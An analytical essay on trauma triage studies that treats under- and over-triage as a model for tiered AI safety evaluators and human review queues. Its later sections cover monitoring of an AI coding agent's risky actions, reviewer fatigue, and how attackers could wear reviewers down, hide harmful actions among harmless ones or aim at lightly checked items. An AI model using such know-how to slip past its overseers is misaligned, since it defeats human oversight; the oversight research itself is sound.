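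The matrix can make a poor record look acceptable because mild patients fill its lower rows. If the full team had met only 55 of the 100 patients with major injuries, along with 29 mild ones, over-triage would still be 35%. Under-triage would be 45 out of 916, or 4.9%, so the hospital could report a rate below 5% after failing to call the full team for nearly half of its worst-injured patients. Someone who saw only the rate would miss this, but a careful reviewer would notice, since the American College of Surgeons told centres to examine in depth every patient with a score above 15 who did not get the full team.

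An AI cascade can create the same false impression. If an operator divides the missed hazards by all the items the first tier accepted, a large volume of harmless traffic will keep the figure low even if many hazards get through.

### How far practice is from the limits

Kang and colleagues cite a systematic review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. Differences in definitions and in the choice of patients probably account for part of that spread. Becker's Hospital Review reports on a study of more than 93,000 US adults that found 69% under-triage, but the study included only patients who had first gone to hospitals that weren't trauma centres. It left out severely injured people whom ambulances had taken straight to a trauma centre. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) covered major trauma patients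 in US emergency departments generally and found that more than a third were under-triaged.

Two US studies by Newgard and colleagues, which Kang and colleagues also cite, measured the accuracy of the national field triage criteria. In one, the criteria identified 85.8% of severely injured patients and correctly excluded 68.7% of the others. In the other, a prospective study, the figures were 66.2% and 87.8%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are severely injured. At the first study's rates, the criteria would miss 14 severe patients and send 282 non-severe patients to the trauma centre, where they would make up 77% of arrivals. At the second study's rates, the criteria would miss 34 severe patients and send 110 non-severe patients, who would make up 62% of arrivals. Both sets of rates exceed the limits on under-triage and over-triage.

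Some severe injuries are hard to see at the roadside. Hasler, Rauer and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, examined 9,595 patients in the Swiss Trauma Register, which covers people with a score above 15 or a serious head injury. About 26% had gone to a regional hospital first and reached a major trauma centre only by transfer. Among those with a severe brain injury and no other major trauma, the share was 34%. The true rate of under-triage may be higher, because the register leaves out patients who never reached a major centre.

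Two thirds of the patients in the register scored 13 to 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15, when they reached the emergency department. They were awake and more or less coherent. Yet about 40% of the younger patients in this group, and 60% to 75% of those over 65, had a severe brain injury. Like the message about a "minor wound", these cases look easy at the first tier, and even a confident judgment there can miss a serious problem.

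A more deliberate first tier can sort patients well by severity, as a regional trauma system in the Northern French Alps shows. Bouzat, Ageron and colleagues (2015), in *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients*, followed 3,428 patients with suspected severe trauma from 2009 to 2011. In this system, an emergency physician at the scene is supposed to grade each patient A, B or C, and the grade helps determine the hospital. Severity scores were above 15 in 89% of A patients, 64% of B patients and 31% of C patients. Physicians graded 2,572 patients. The other 856 either saw no physician before hospital or saw one who didn't use the scale.

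| | Graded | Ungraded |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients sent to a Level III centre (under-triage) | 17.6% | 37.2% |
| Mild patients sent to a Level I or II centre (over-triage) | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Mild patients as a share of arrivals at Level I and II centres | about 52% | about 45% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, is the one to compare with the College's 35% limit. The system is well over that limit, but by less than 76.6% suggests. If the graded patients had fared like the ungraded ones, there would have been about 233 more cases of under-triage and 264 fewer of over-triage. Grading was therefore associated with roughly one extra mildly injured patient at a major centre for each severely injured patient who avoided the wrong hospital, which seems worthwhile.

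We can't credit the scale with all of this. Among the ungraded patients, under-triage was 42% when no physician had assessed them before hospital and 13% when one had. Much of the benefit may come from having a physician at the scene, whether or not the physician uses the scale. The graded and ungraded groups also differed in other ways, with more skiing accidents among the ungraded.

Bouzat and colleagues also report rates using definitions better suited to a mountain region. They no longer count a severe patient as under-triaged if a Level III centre treated the patient successfully without a transfer to a bigger centre, and they count a mild patient as over-triaged only if a major centre called its trauma team. Under-triage among graded patients then falls from 17.6% to 8.5%, and over-triage from 76.6% to 58.8%, although where patients were sent did not change. The new definition of under-triage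 depends on what happened afterwards, so a risky decision that turned out well no longer counts as under-triage.

### The price of avoiding one more miss

To decide which of its rules to keep, a hospital needs to know how many false alarms each rule causes for every miss it prevents, which overall rates don't show. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU* (Braken, Amsler and Gross, 2018) reports these numbers for a Swiss hospital that had adopted a German list of criteria for calling its trauma team. Over three years the team treated 1,378 patients, of whom 326 were severely injured and the other 76.3% had mild injuries. The team was not called for another 80 severely injured patients, so under-triage was 19.7% of all severely injured patients.

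Staff failed to follow the list in most of those cases, since 72 of the 80 patients met at least one criterion. Braken and colleagues estimate that full compliance would have cut under-triage to 2.0%, or 8 patients out of 406. That assumes staff would still have used their own judgment to call the team for the 15 severely injured patients who met no criterion, as they did in practice. Following the list alone would have missed those 15 too, for a total of 23, or 5.7%.

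The researchers then simulated changes to the list among the 1,378 patients the team had treated. One change dropped the criterion that triggers an alarm for people in cars and trucks if the crash occurs at 50 km/h or more or crushes the bodywork by at least 50 cm. Another narrowed the criterion for reduced consciousness from a Glasgow score below 14 to one below 9.

| Criteria used | False activations | Misses | False activations avoided per extra miss |
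|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 913 | 15 | |
| Car and truck criterion dropped | 656 | 23 | 32 |
| Consciousness criterion narrowed | 885 | 24 | 3 |
| Both changes | 622 | 35 | 15 |

Dropping the car criterion avoids 257 false activations but misses 8 more severely injured patients. Narrowing the consciousness criterion avoids only 28 false activations and misses 9 more such patients. Of the 265 patients who met only the car criterion, 3% were severely injured, compared with 24% of the 37 who depended on the wider consciousness criterion.

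Which changes to make depends on the loss ratio, the number of false activations that are as bad as one miss. At a ratio of 10, the hospital should drop the car criterion, which would avoid 257 false activations and add misses as bad as 80. It should leave the consciousness criterion alone, because narrowing it would avoid 28 false activations and add misses as bad as 90. At a ratio of 100, both criteria should stay as they are. Evaluating the two changes only in combination can hide a bad one. At a ratio of 10, making both looks worthwhile because together they would avoid 291 false activations and add misses as bad as 200, but the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 91 false activations, compared with 177 from dropping the car criterion alone.

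The two over-triage figures in the Swiss paper's abstract, 76.3% in practice and 62.4% without the car criterion, can't be compared directly because the first is a share of the team's patients and the second is a share of the mild patients. By the College's method, dropping the car criterion would lower over-triage from 74.6% to 68.4%, still about twice the limit. Narrowing the consciousness criterion would leave it at 74.6%, because the change would remove severe patients from the team's caseload along with mild ones.

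The exchange rates are rough. Each rests on only 8 or 9 extra misses, so chance alone could easily halve or double it. The simulation also omits the 80 severely injured patients who never got the team, some of whom may have met only the car criterion. It leaves out, too, the mildly injured patients whom staff rightly or wrongly left to the emergency department. But the gap between 32 and 3 is wide enough that the order of the two criteria is probably right.

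### Why a limit does not give a loss ratio

The College's limits may suggest how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm. Comparing numbers of patients seems more sensible than dividing 35% by 5%, which gives 7 but is meaningless because the percentages refer to different groups of patients. In the example of 1,000 patients, a system exactly at both limits has 51 cases of over-triage and 5 of under-triage, so perhaps the College thinks a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

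The same reasoning gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the 2006 limits, because with over-triage at 50%, 95 mild patients would arrive with the 95 severe ones. That would mean the College almost halved the importance of a missed severe injury between 2006 and 2014, though it gave the same reason for putting misses first in both editions. It more likely thought trauma systems could manage with less over-triage.

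The error is using totals, which include all the easy decisions already made, when a loss ratio applies to the next decision, whether to accept more false alarms to avoid one more miss. Under the full Swiss list there were 913 false activations and 15 misses, a ratio of 61 to 1. But for the two criteria that Braken and colleagues tested, avoiding the last few misses added 32 and 3 false activations per miss avoided.

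The number of needless journeys it takes to avoid one more miss depends on the patients and on what the crew can observe. Imagine two regions that each miss 6 of 100 severely injured patients and want to get down to 5. In the first, the sixth patient is one of 10 with an unusual symptom, so catching that patient means sending all 10 to the trauma centre, 9 of them needlessly. In the second, the sixth patient is one of 400 who all look alike, so 399 journeys would be needless. If a miss is as bad as 100 needless journeys, the first region should meet the 5% limit and the second should not. The two regions should therefore have different rates of under-triage, even if people in both place the same value on a patient's life.

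A fixed limit on the miss rate doesn't account for how many false activations a change saves per added miss. With the full list of criteria, the simulated miss rate at the Swiss hospital was 4.6%, just inside the 5% limit. Dropping the car criterion would raise it to 7.1%, and narrowing the consciousness criterion would raise it to 7.4%. A hospital that held strictly to 5% would reject both changes, although one saves ten times as many false activations per added miss as the other. By keeping the car criterion, it would in effect be accepting 32 false activations to avoid each miss, a ratio that nobody at the College or the hospital had chosen.

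## What under-triage costs in lives

To decide how many false alarms one miss is worth, a hospital needs to know how often a miss leads to a death that better care would have prevented. Some under-triaged patients would have died even in the best trauma centre, so researchers can't just count the deaths. They have to compare under-triaged patients with those who got the right level of care, but the two groups differ in age, health and injuries as well as in treatment.

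### Does trauma-centre care lower mortality?

Under-triage can lead to deaths only if the care that patients miss would have helped them. The main evidence that trauma-centre care helps is *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality* (2006), which compared 18 US hospitals that had a Level I trauma centre with 51 that had no trauma centre. The patients were aged 18 to 84 and had moderate to severe injuries. The researchers had complete data on 1,104 who died in hospital and 4,087 who left alive. Because the two kinds of hospital treat different patients, the researchers weighted the data to make the groups similar in their recorded characteristics.

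After this adjustment, 7.6% of patients died in hospital at the trauma centres and 9.5% at the other hospitals. Within a year, 10.4% and 13.8% had died, or one death avoided for about every 29 patients treated at a trauma centre. The estimate for deaths in hospital is imprecise, and the true reduction in risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 34%. Most of the benefit appeared to go to patients with more severe injuries, so the average probably understates the added risk to a severely injured patient who goes to the wrong hospital.

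Weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, but other kinds of study support the same conclusion. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a statewide trauma system in 2000, and *A statewide system of trauma care in Victoria* (2008) found that the adjusted risk of death from major trauma fell over the following years. Other medical advances may explain part of the fall.

A Dutch study, *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients*, followed under-triaged patients who first went to a lower-level centre. Doctors later transferred 30.2% of them to a higher-level one. The transferred patients had a one-third lower risk of dying within 30 days than those who stayed, even when the comparison excluded patients who died in the emergency department before anyone could move them. Late escalation may still save lives, although doctors may have chosen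 to transfer the patients with the best chances of survival.

### Death rates after under-triage

*Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* (Rehn, Eken and colleagues, 2009) studied seven years of records from Ullevål University Hospital in Oslo. Of 2,221 severely injured patients, 219 were under-triaged, meaning no trauma team met them on arrival. Within 30 days, 42 of the 219 had died (19%), compared with 316 of the other 2,002 (16%). The odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) were 1.27 times as high for the under-triaged patients, a difference small enough to be chance. After adjustment for the Injury Severity Score, their odds were 2.34 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.59 to 3.43.

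The ratio rose because the under-triaged patients were generally less badly hurt. On arrival, 29% of them had abnormal vital signs, compared with 48% of the others, and fewer needed long intensive care. They would be expected to die less often than the others, but they died slightly more often. An invented example with 100 patients in each group shows why this raises the ratio.

| | Under-triaged | Correctly triaged |
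|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries | 12 of 80 died (15%) | 4 of 50 died (8%) |
| Extreme injuries | 8 of 20 died (40%) | 12 of 50 died (24%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 died | 16 of 100 died |

Overall, the odds of death are 1.3 times as high for under-triaged patients as for correctly triaged ones. Among patients with similar injuries, they are about twice as high. The overall ratio is lower because half of the correctly triaged patients have extreme injuries.

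Rehn and colleagues did not adjust the odds of death for age, however, and 34% of their under-triaged patients were over 70, compared with 7% of the others. Suppose that 40% of severely injured people over 70 die and 10% of younger ones do, whether or not a trauma team meets them. With the Oslo age mix, about 20% of the under-triaged patients and 12% of the others would die. The odds ratio would be 1.8 even though the trauma team made no difference. Age could therefore explain much of the odds ratio of 2.34.

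A far larger US study, *Undertriage after severe injury among United States trauma center* (2018), found a smaller effect. Of 348,394 severely injured patients, 11,578 were under-triaged, and their odds of death were 1.32 times those of the rest.

Choi, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Right patient to the right place*, did account for age. They paired 484 severely injured South Koreans who had not gone directly to the regional trauma centre with 484 who had, matching them on age, sex, blood pressure and injury scores. In hospital, 20% of the under-triaged patients died, compared with 13% of the others. But the two groups still differed in other ways. Among the under-triaged patients, 25% had fallen at ground level, compared with 3% of the others, and more had a history of stroke or cancer. They were also almost twice as likely to be unresponsive on arrival, which could be because of the delay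 or because their injuries were worse to begin with.

### The Michigan figures

*Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria* (Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues, 2018) covers 51,792 patients at 29 Michigan trauma centres. The College lists six criteria that should always bring the full trauma team, and the data covered four of them: low blood pressure, failing breathing, a gunshot wound in or near the trunk, and a Glasgow Coma Scale score below 9. Of the 6,080 patients who met at least one of these four criteria, a third did not get the full team.

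The paper reports that 30% of under-triaged patients with a danger sign died, compared with 21% of correctly triaged patients with a danger sign and 4% of patients without one. The paper's counts do not support reading this as a comparison of missed patients, properly treated patients and patients who never needed the team.

The 4% refers to 5,572 patients who had a severity score above 15 and did not get the full team. They were also under-triaged by the study's definition, and they make up 88% of its under-triaged patients.

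The 21% is also hard to interpret because that group mixes severe and mild injuries, while everyone in the 30% group had a score above 15. The 21% group includes about 1,300 patients with a danger sign but a low score who did not get the full team, and only 6% of them died. Among patients with a danger sign who did get the full team, 26% died, and many of these patients also had low scores. If the low-scoring patients who got the full team also died at a rate of 6%, the published counts imply a death rate of about 37% for severely injured patients who got the full team, compared with 30% for those who didn't. The 6% is an assumption, but it would have to be above 19% for the severely injured patients who got the full team to have the lower death rate.

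Staff presumably called the full team for the patients who were closest to death, so the difference between 30% and 21% doesn't mean that the team does harm, and it can't show how many lives the team saves. When Tignanelli and colleagues presented the work, a surgeon in the audience asked whether the patients had died from delays in their care or from the underlying injury, and the data can't settle that.

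The study's better evidence comes from comparing hospitals. At centres that followed the criteria more closely, the odds of death were 20% lower after adjustment for age, injuries and other factors. Tignanelli and colleagues acknowledge that these centres may simply have been better at trauma care in general.

### Studies that found no extra deaths

In several European studies, under-triaged patients died less often than the patients they were compared with. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* (Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues, 2024) collected data prospectively at 12 major trauma centres in Germany and Switzerland. *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers* (Hamada, Delhaye and colleagues, 2019) followed road accident victims in the Paris region and counted those who reached a trauma centre only by transfer as under-triaged.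 *Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?* (Van Ameijden, Boele van Hensbroek and colleagues, 2025) used the Dutch national registry to study people aged 70 and over. *Characteristics and demography of low energy fall injuries* covered people over 60 who had fallen from a low height. The table gives the unadjusted death rates.

| Study | Deaths counted | Under-triaged | Comparison group |
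|---|---|---|---|
| Düsing and colleagues | Within 48 hours | 5% of 40 | 10% of 221 |
| Hamada and colleagues | Within 30 days | 2% of 381 | 7% of 4,031 |
| Van Ameijden and colleagues | In hospital | 23% of 4,100 | 33% of 6,321 |
| *Low energy fall injuries* | Within 30 days | 26% of 43 | 43% of 47 |

Differences in injuries probably explain most of this. In the Dutch data, 28% of patients at major centres were deeply unconscious on arrival (a Glasgow score of 8 or less), compared with 8% at other hospitals. Hamada and colleagues did adjust for such differences, and found that transferred patients had 0.80 times the odds of death of patients taken directly. The plausible range is 0.3 to 1.9, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit from going to the local hospital first or nearly twice the odds of death.

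The German and Swiss study is small too. Two deaths among 40 patients are compatible with a true death rate from about 1% to 17%. All 40 were already in a major trauma centre, where the same doctors treated them whether or not the ambulance crew had called ahead. Under-triage there meant a slower or smaller response, a milder error than sending someone to a hospital with no neurosurgeon.

Brune, Bittner and colleagues (2025), in *Traumateamaktivierung nach Verkehrsunfällen*, report no deaths among under-triaged patients at a trauma centre in Essen. They compared the year before and the year after new German guidelines dropped most criteria based on how an accident happened. Trauma team activations after traffic accidents fell from 257 to 157. The number of patients who needed intensive care but were treated without the trauma team rose from one to three, and all four survived. This is encouraging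 about dropping those criteria, but four patients are too few to show much about mortality. Only 81 of the 1,438 patients were 70 or older, and the study left out falls at home, which account for most deaths after under-triage in the Norwegian data discussed below.

### Patients who die before a transfer

A study that identifies under-triaged patients at the trauma centre misses those who died before they could be transferred there. Hamada and colleagues looked for these missing deaths by linking the trauma registry to police and ambulance records, and identified 43 people who had died in lower-level hospitals. Of the 381 patients who were transferred, 9 died, a death rate of 2%. Including the 43 raises the rate to 12%, compared with 7% for patients taken directly to the trauma centre.

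The 12% overestimates the risk because the calculation still omits severely injured people who stayed in a local hospital and survived. Some of the 43 may also have been beyond help. French ambulance doctors continue resuscitation until they reach the hospital, so a death that another country would record as happening before arrival can be counted as a hospital death. But a comparison that can change from 2% against 7% to 12% against 7% is weak evidence that under-triage is harmless.

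Hamada and colleagues also give a rate of "undertriage leading to death" of 0.15%. They used the Cribari method, so the many mildly injured patients at other hospitals keep this figure low. It also doesn't separate deaths that a trauma centre would have prevented from those it wouldn't. The records are more useful for setting an upper limit on the deaths that better triage could have prevented. Of 947 road deaths, 60% happened at the scene. The 43 deaths in lower-level hospitals and the 44 that the researchers couldn't locate make up 9% of the total, so better triage between hospitals could have prevented only a small share of road deaths in the region.

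The same gap affects research on children. In *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita (2026) found no link between under-triage and how well children functioned afterwards, but they note that their data exclude children who died before arrival or whom local hospitals never transferred.

### Old age and limits on treatment

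*The Norwegian national trauma registry* (Ringdal, Holm and Røise, 2025) reports that in 2023, hospitals under-triaged 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24%), receiving them without a trauma team. Of the 254, 38 died. All but two of those who died were over 64, and all but one had been hurt in a low-energy fall, such as tripping on a rug. The true number of under-triaged patients may be higher, because only 28 of the 38 hospitals search for them systematically.

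The 38 deaths cannot all be attributed to under-triage. A frail 90-year-old with a large brain bleed may die whatever the hospital does. Doctors, patients and families also sometimes decide against intensive treatment. If that is why nobody called the trauma team, the team's absence didn't cause the death, and the case may not be an error. In the study by Düsing and colleagues, both patients who died after under-triage were in their nineties with severe head injuries, and the researchers did not know whether anyone had decided against intensive treatment.

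The study of low-energy falls offers slight evidence of the same thing. Of the 11 under-triaged patients who died within 30 days, 5 died after leaving hospital, compared with 2 of the 20 deaths among patients met by a trauma team. Some of the five may have gone home or to a nursing home for end-of-life care, but missed injuries could produce the same pattern.

*Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* covered 1,143 injured children in the Northern French Alps, with an average age of 10, so frailty can't explain its results. Among those who needed specialised care, going to the wrong hospital raised the risk of death within 24 hours by 3.1 or 6.0 percentage points, depending on the method of adjustment. Only 19 children died, so a few more or fewer deaths would change the result. The study still suggests that old age doesn't fully explain the link between under-triage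 and death.

### How many deaths does a miss cause?

Under-triage probably kills some patients, but how many is uncertain. The US comparison of hospitals implies about 2 extra deaths in hospital per 100 patients treated outside a trauma centre, and more than 3 within a year. The Korean pairs imply about 8 extra deaths per 100. If the lack of a trauma team caused all of the adjusted difference in Oslo, it would account for about 22 of the 42 deaths, or 10 per 100 under-triaged patients. The true figure could be close to zero where under-triaged patients are already in a major centre.

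In the simulation by Braken and colleagues, the Swiss hospital's car criterion caused 32 false activations for each miss it prevented. At 10 extra deaths per 100 misses, that is about 320 false activations per death prevented, and at 2 per 100 it is about 1,600. The wider consciousness criterion caused 3 false activations per miss prevented, or about 30 to 150 per death prevented. The uncertainty about deaths is large, but it affects both criteria alike, so the consciousness criterion still causes fewer false activations per death prevented.

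Some misses are more dangerous than others, and that comparison doesn't account for the difference. In Michigan, 217 of the 728 under-triaged patients with a danger sign died, compared with 216 of the 5,572 without one. Even if the full team could have saved everyone who died, a hospital would have to correct about 26 misses to save one life among patients without a danger sign, compared with between 3 and 4 among patients with one. Tignanelli and colleagues calculate that following the criteria every time would have eliminated all 728 misses of patients with a danger sign and added only 1,311 cases of over-triage, fewer than two per miss.

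A hospital that tried only to lower its overall rate of under-triage might spend most of its effort on the 5,572 cases. The same could happen to a tiered evaluator if its operator assigned the same loss to every miss.

### Injuries that look mild

Under-triage mainly affects people whose injuries don't look serious. In Oslo, the trauma team was absent for 34% of severely injured patients over 70, compared with 6% of those under 55. It was absent for 27% of those hurt in falls and 5% of those hurt in other ways. Most under-triaged patients (71%) had normal vital signs when they reached the emergency department. Women were also more likely to be under-triaged, largely because the injured women were older.

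Van Ameijden and colleagues found the same pattern in the choice of hospital. Older people tended to go to a major centre if their injuries were easy to recognise or they had been in an obviously violent accident. Those who had simply fallen over more often went elsewhere. Local hospitals then transferred 458 patients directly to a major centre. In more than half of these patients, a brain scan revealed a very severe head injury that the ambulance crew couldn't see, and 84% of those with a recorded Glasgow score had been fully or almost fully conscious.

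Patients who appear mildly hurt can have injuries far above the cut-off for severe injury. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* reports 12 deaths among under-triaged patients at a Norwegian trauma centre. All 12 had fallen, and their median age was 80. Their median score on a newer version of the injury severity scale was 46 out of 75, about three times the usual cut-off.

Patients who look well often still have warning signs. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* examined 16 under-triaged patients, most of them hurt in low-energy falls, and found that 10 met at least one of the national criteria for calling the trauma team. For half of the 16, the information needed to check the criteria was available before they arrived. Applying the existing criteria would have caught many of these patients without a new test or a change in the threshold.

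### Better judgment at the first tier

A more skilled first tier can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold usually can't. Rehn and colleagues compared the results of Oslo ambulances that carried an anaesthetist with those that carried only paramedics, before and after the hospital introduced written criteria for calling the trauma team. Over-triage here is the share of activations for patients without severe injuries.

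| | Under-triage, 1996 | Over-triage, 1996 | Under-triage, 2001–07 | Over-triage, 2001–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists | 6% | 44% | 2% | 35% |
| Paramedics | 17% | 67% | 17% | 66% |

The anaesthetists under-triaged and over-triaged less often than the paramedics in both periods. In the second period they also met the accepted limits for both errors, while the paramedics' results hardly changed after the criteria came in. The anaesthetists seem to have applied the criteria with better judgment. When the type of accident was the only reason for calling the team, half of their patients were severely injured, compared with 15% of the paramedics'. The anaesthetists were also about twice as likely to record a full set of vital signs.

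Part of the gap reflects differences between the patients. The median severity score was 17 for those who came with an anaesthetist and 5 for those who came with paramedics. Severe cases are easier to recognise when they are more extreme, and over-triage measured this way tends to be lower where severe injuries are common. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, falls and vital signs, but not for injury severity, and still found that the odds of under-triage were almost six times as high with paramedics.

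People applying written rules sometimes do better when they can also use their own judgment. Düsing and colleagues calculated that strict use of the German criteria would have missed 23% of severely injured patients, while the crews, who could depart from the criteria, missed 15%.

From 2016, the South Korean trauma centre that Choi and colleagues studied tried to improve the first tier without putting a doctor in every ambulance. It ran a telephone line staffed by trauma surgeons around the clock. The centre encouraged crews to call whenever a patient met any of the field triage criteria, even when they felt sure, and gave them feedback after each case. By 2021, surgeons were advising on 97% of cases, up from 32%, and under-triage had fallen from 32.7% to 6.3%.

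The counts behind those percentages barely changed, from 55 under-triaged patients in the first year to 52 in the last. The rate fell because the number of severely injured patients who went directly to the centre rose from 113 to 768. Crews may have learned to bring in people they would once have taken elsewhere, but the centre was also new and growing, and the country was improving its emergency services. Mortality among severely injured patients fell from 21.4% to 10% over the same years, and the study can't show how much of that drop the telephone line caused.

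## The cost of false alarms and limited review capacity

Under-triage can kill, which is a reason to escalate everything that might be hazardous. But if reviewers already have too much to do, lowering the bar for escalation can make them miss more hazards. Every escalation takes up a reviewer's time, and when hazards are rare, nearly all of the extra items will be harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

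Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 items are hazardous, and that the first tier escalates all 100 along with 495 (5%) of the harmless ones. About one in six of the 595 items that reach the second tier is a hazard. If just 10 items were hazardous, a first tier with the same error rates would escalate those 10 and about 500 harmless items, or one hazard in every 51 items.

Attacks on a public AI service can be even rarer. At the error rates Kramár and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts, a million prompts containing 100 attacks would produce about 91 true alarms and 3,000 false ones.

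A large number of false alarms isn't in itself a reason to escalate less. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, 495 needless reviews are worth doing to catch a single hazard. But the basic threshold formula counts every review as equally burdensome, however many there are. If each review takes two minutes, 595 reviews a day take almost 20 hours. Two people working eight-hour days can finish 480, so the backlog grows by 115 items a day unless someone approves them without reading them properly.

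### Reviewers who tire

To see what happens when reviewers get worse as escalations pile up, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person overseeing an AI coding agent. The agent proposes actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. A guard scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to the person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, most of them deliberately difficult to judge, and assigned these costs:

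| Label | Number of actions | Cost if the guard allows it | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

With a reviewer who never errs, these costs strongly favour escalation. Allowing all 125 actions would cost an average of 14.5 per action, while escalating all of them would cost about 0.6. The guard, which used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to score the unclear cases, could not do much better than escalating everything. To avoid letting through any of the 83 dangerous actions (those that need approval or should be blocked), it had to escalate nearly every safe one.

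The simulation then makes the reviewer fallible. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the number a person can do before tiring, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review. Reliability falls to 50% at the 50th review and reaches its floor of 20% at the 65th.

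Suppose a guard escalates 40 actions, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, spread evenly through the queue. The reviewer catches about 94% of the 8, so about 2.5 dangerous actions get through, including the 2 that the guard allowed. If a lower threshold doubles the queue to 80 and brings in all 10 dangerous actions, the reviewer catches only about 65% of them. About 3.5 then get through, even though the guard no longer misses any.

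Turan found the same pattern with the 125 actions.

| Reviews before the person tires | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 (57%) of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 35 (42%) at the best threshold. Doubling the capacity to 50 while still escalating everything helps slightly more, cutting misses to 39%.

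A load-aware threshold accounts for how each review affects later ones. At Turan's costs, an action that is either safe or should be blocked should go to a fresh reviewer if the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%, because 2% of 50, the cost of a missed hazard, equals the cost of a false alarm. Once reliability has started to fall, each extra review lowers the chance of catching each later hazard by two percentage points. If five more hazards arrive before reliability reaches its floor, one more review adds an expected loss of 5 to its own cost of 1, which raises the threshold from 2% to at least 12%.

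In Turan's comparison, the load-aware guard used a risk-score threshold of 35 instead of 10, which cut the share of safe actions it escalated from 88% to 26%. This also made it harder for an attacker to hide a harmful action among many harmless ones, though a persistent attacker could still wear the reviewer down.

These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan explicitly says nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The curve has no term for rest, so it can't show whether breaks or shift changes would solve the problem. It also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which real people don't. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous. In ordinary traffic far fewer would be, so the reviewer would spend nearly all of that limited attention on false alarms. The labels are also debatable. When three language models played a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer,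 the cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

### Reviews that hold up other reviews

Even reviewers who never tire have limited time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts, where each review delays the tasks behind it. The average wait is the average time per task multiplied by a factor for how much that time varies and by a congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The congestion factor is 1 when the team is busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. If work arrives at least as fast as the team can do it, the backlog grows without limit.

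This makes a team near capacity very sensitive to false alarms. If three people share the 595 two-minute reviews from the earlier example, they are busy 83% of the time and the congestion factor is 4.8. If the first tier's false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 6%, they have 99 more reviews and are busy 96% of the time. The congestion factor rises to 27, so the average wait is more than five times as long. At 7%, the reviews would take more than the team's combined 24 working hours a day.

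The delay affects which drafts are worth reviewing. The benefit of the first minute of review is the chance that the draft contains an error, multiplied by the share of that risk a minute of review removes, multiplied by the loss if the error escapes. The cost is the delay that this minute causes for everything else in the queue. Review is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds the cost, which means:

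chance of an error > congestion cost ÷ (review effectiveness × loss from an escaped error)

This is the basic escalation rule with a cost that rises as reviewers get busier. A review should continue until another minute is no longer worth the delay, which in the model happens when the remaining risk has fallen to the same threshold. With a higher threshold, more drafts therefore go out unread, and reviewed drafts keep more of their risk.

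Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with two workloads that have the same number of drafts. Risky drafts are more common in the second, so reviews and later corrections take more time. The team's utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, the average wait more than doubles, and the review threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% risk of error would be reviewed in the first workload, reducing its risk to 10.6%, but would go out unread in the second. The reviewers check less when there are more errors to find, even though they are weighing the costs correctly.

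The example uses the same loss for every error. If one kind of error did ten times as much harm, its threshold in the busier workload would be about 3.3% at the same congestion cost. Congestion would triple that threshold too, but the busy team would still check drafts for the more harmful error at levels of risk that the less busy team accepts in ordinary drafts. An overloaded team should therefore give up reviews of low-stakes items first. This will save less time than the team expects, though, because in this model the same team has to correct the errors it misses.

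The parameters are illustrative, and the model assumes that errors don't adapt to the reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that people trying to get harmful material past a check could learn which items receive little scrutiny and aim for those. They suggest making some inspections random.

### When over-triage may cost lives

Over-triage does patients little harm in normal times, but in a disaster, mildly injured people can fill a hospital and keep staff from finding the few who need treatment immediately. *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) provides the best-known evidence that this kills people, comparing 10 bombings or groups of bombings between 1969 and 1995.

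Among 1,880 survivors, 294 were critically injured and 37 of those died. Over-triage, here the share of patients sent for immediate care who were not critically injured, ranged from 8% to 80%. Critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who died, ranged from 0% to 37%. The correlation between the two was 0.92. The 1974 pub bombings in Guildford, England, were at the low end of both ranges. Of the 24 patients sent for immediate care, 2 were not critically injured, and none of the 22 critically injured died. The 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut was at the high end, where 77 of the 96 sent for immediate care were not critically injured and 7 of the 19 critically injured died.

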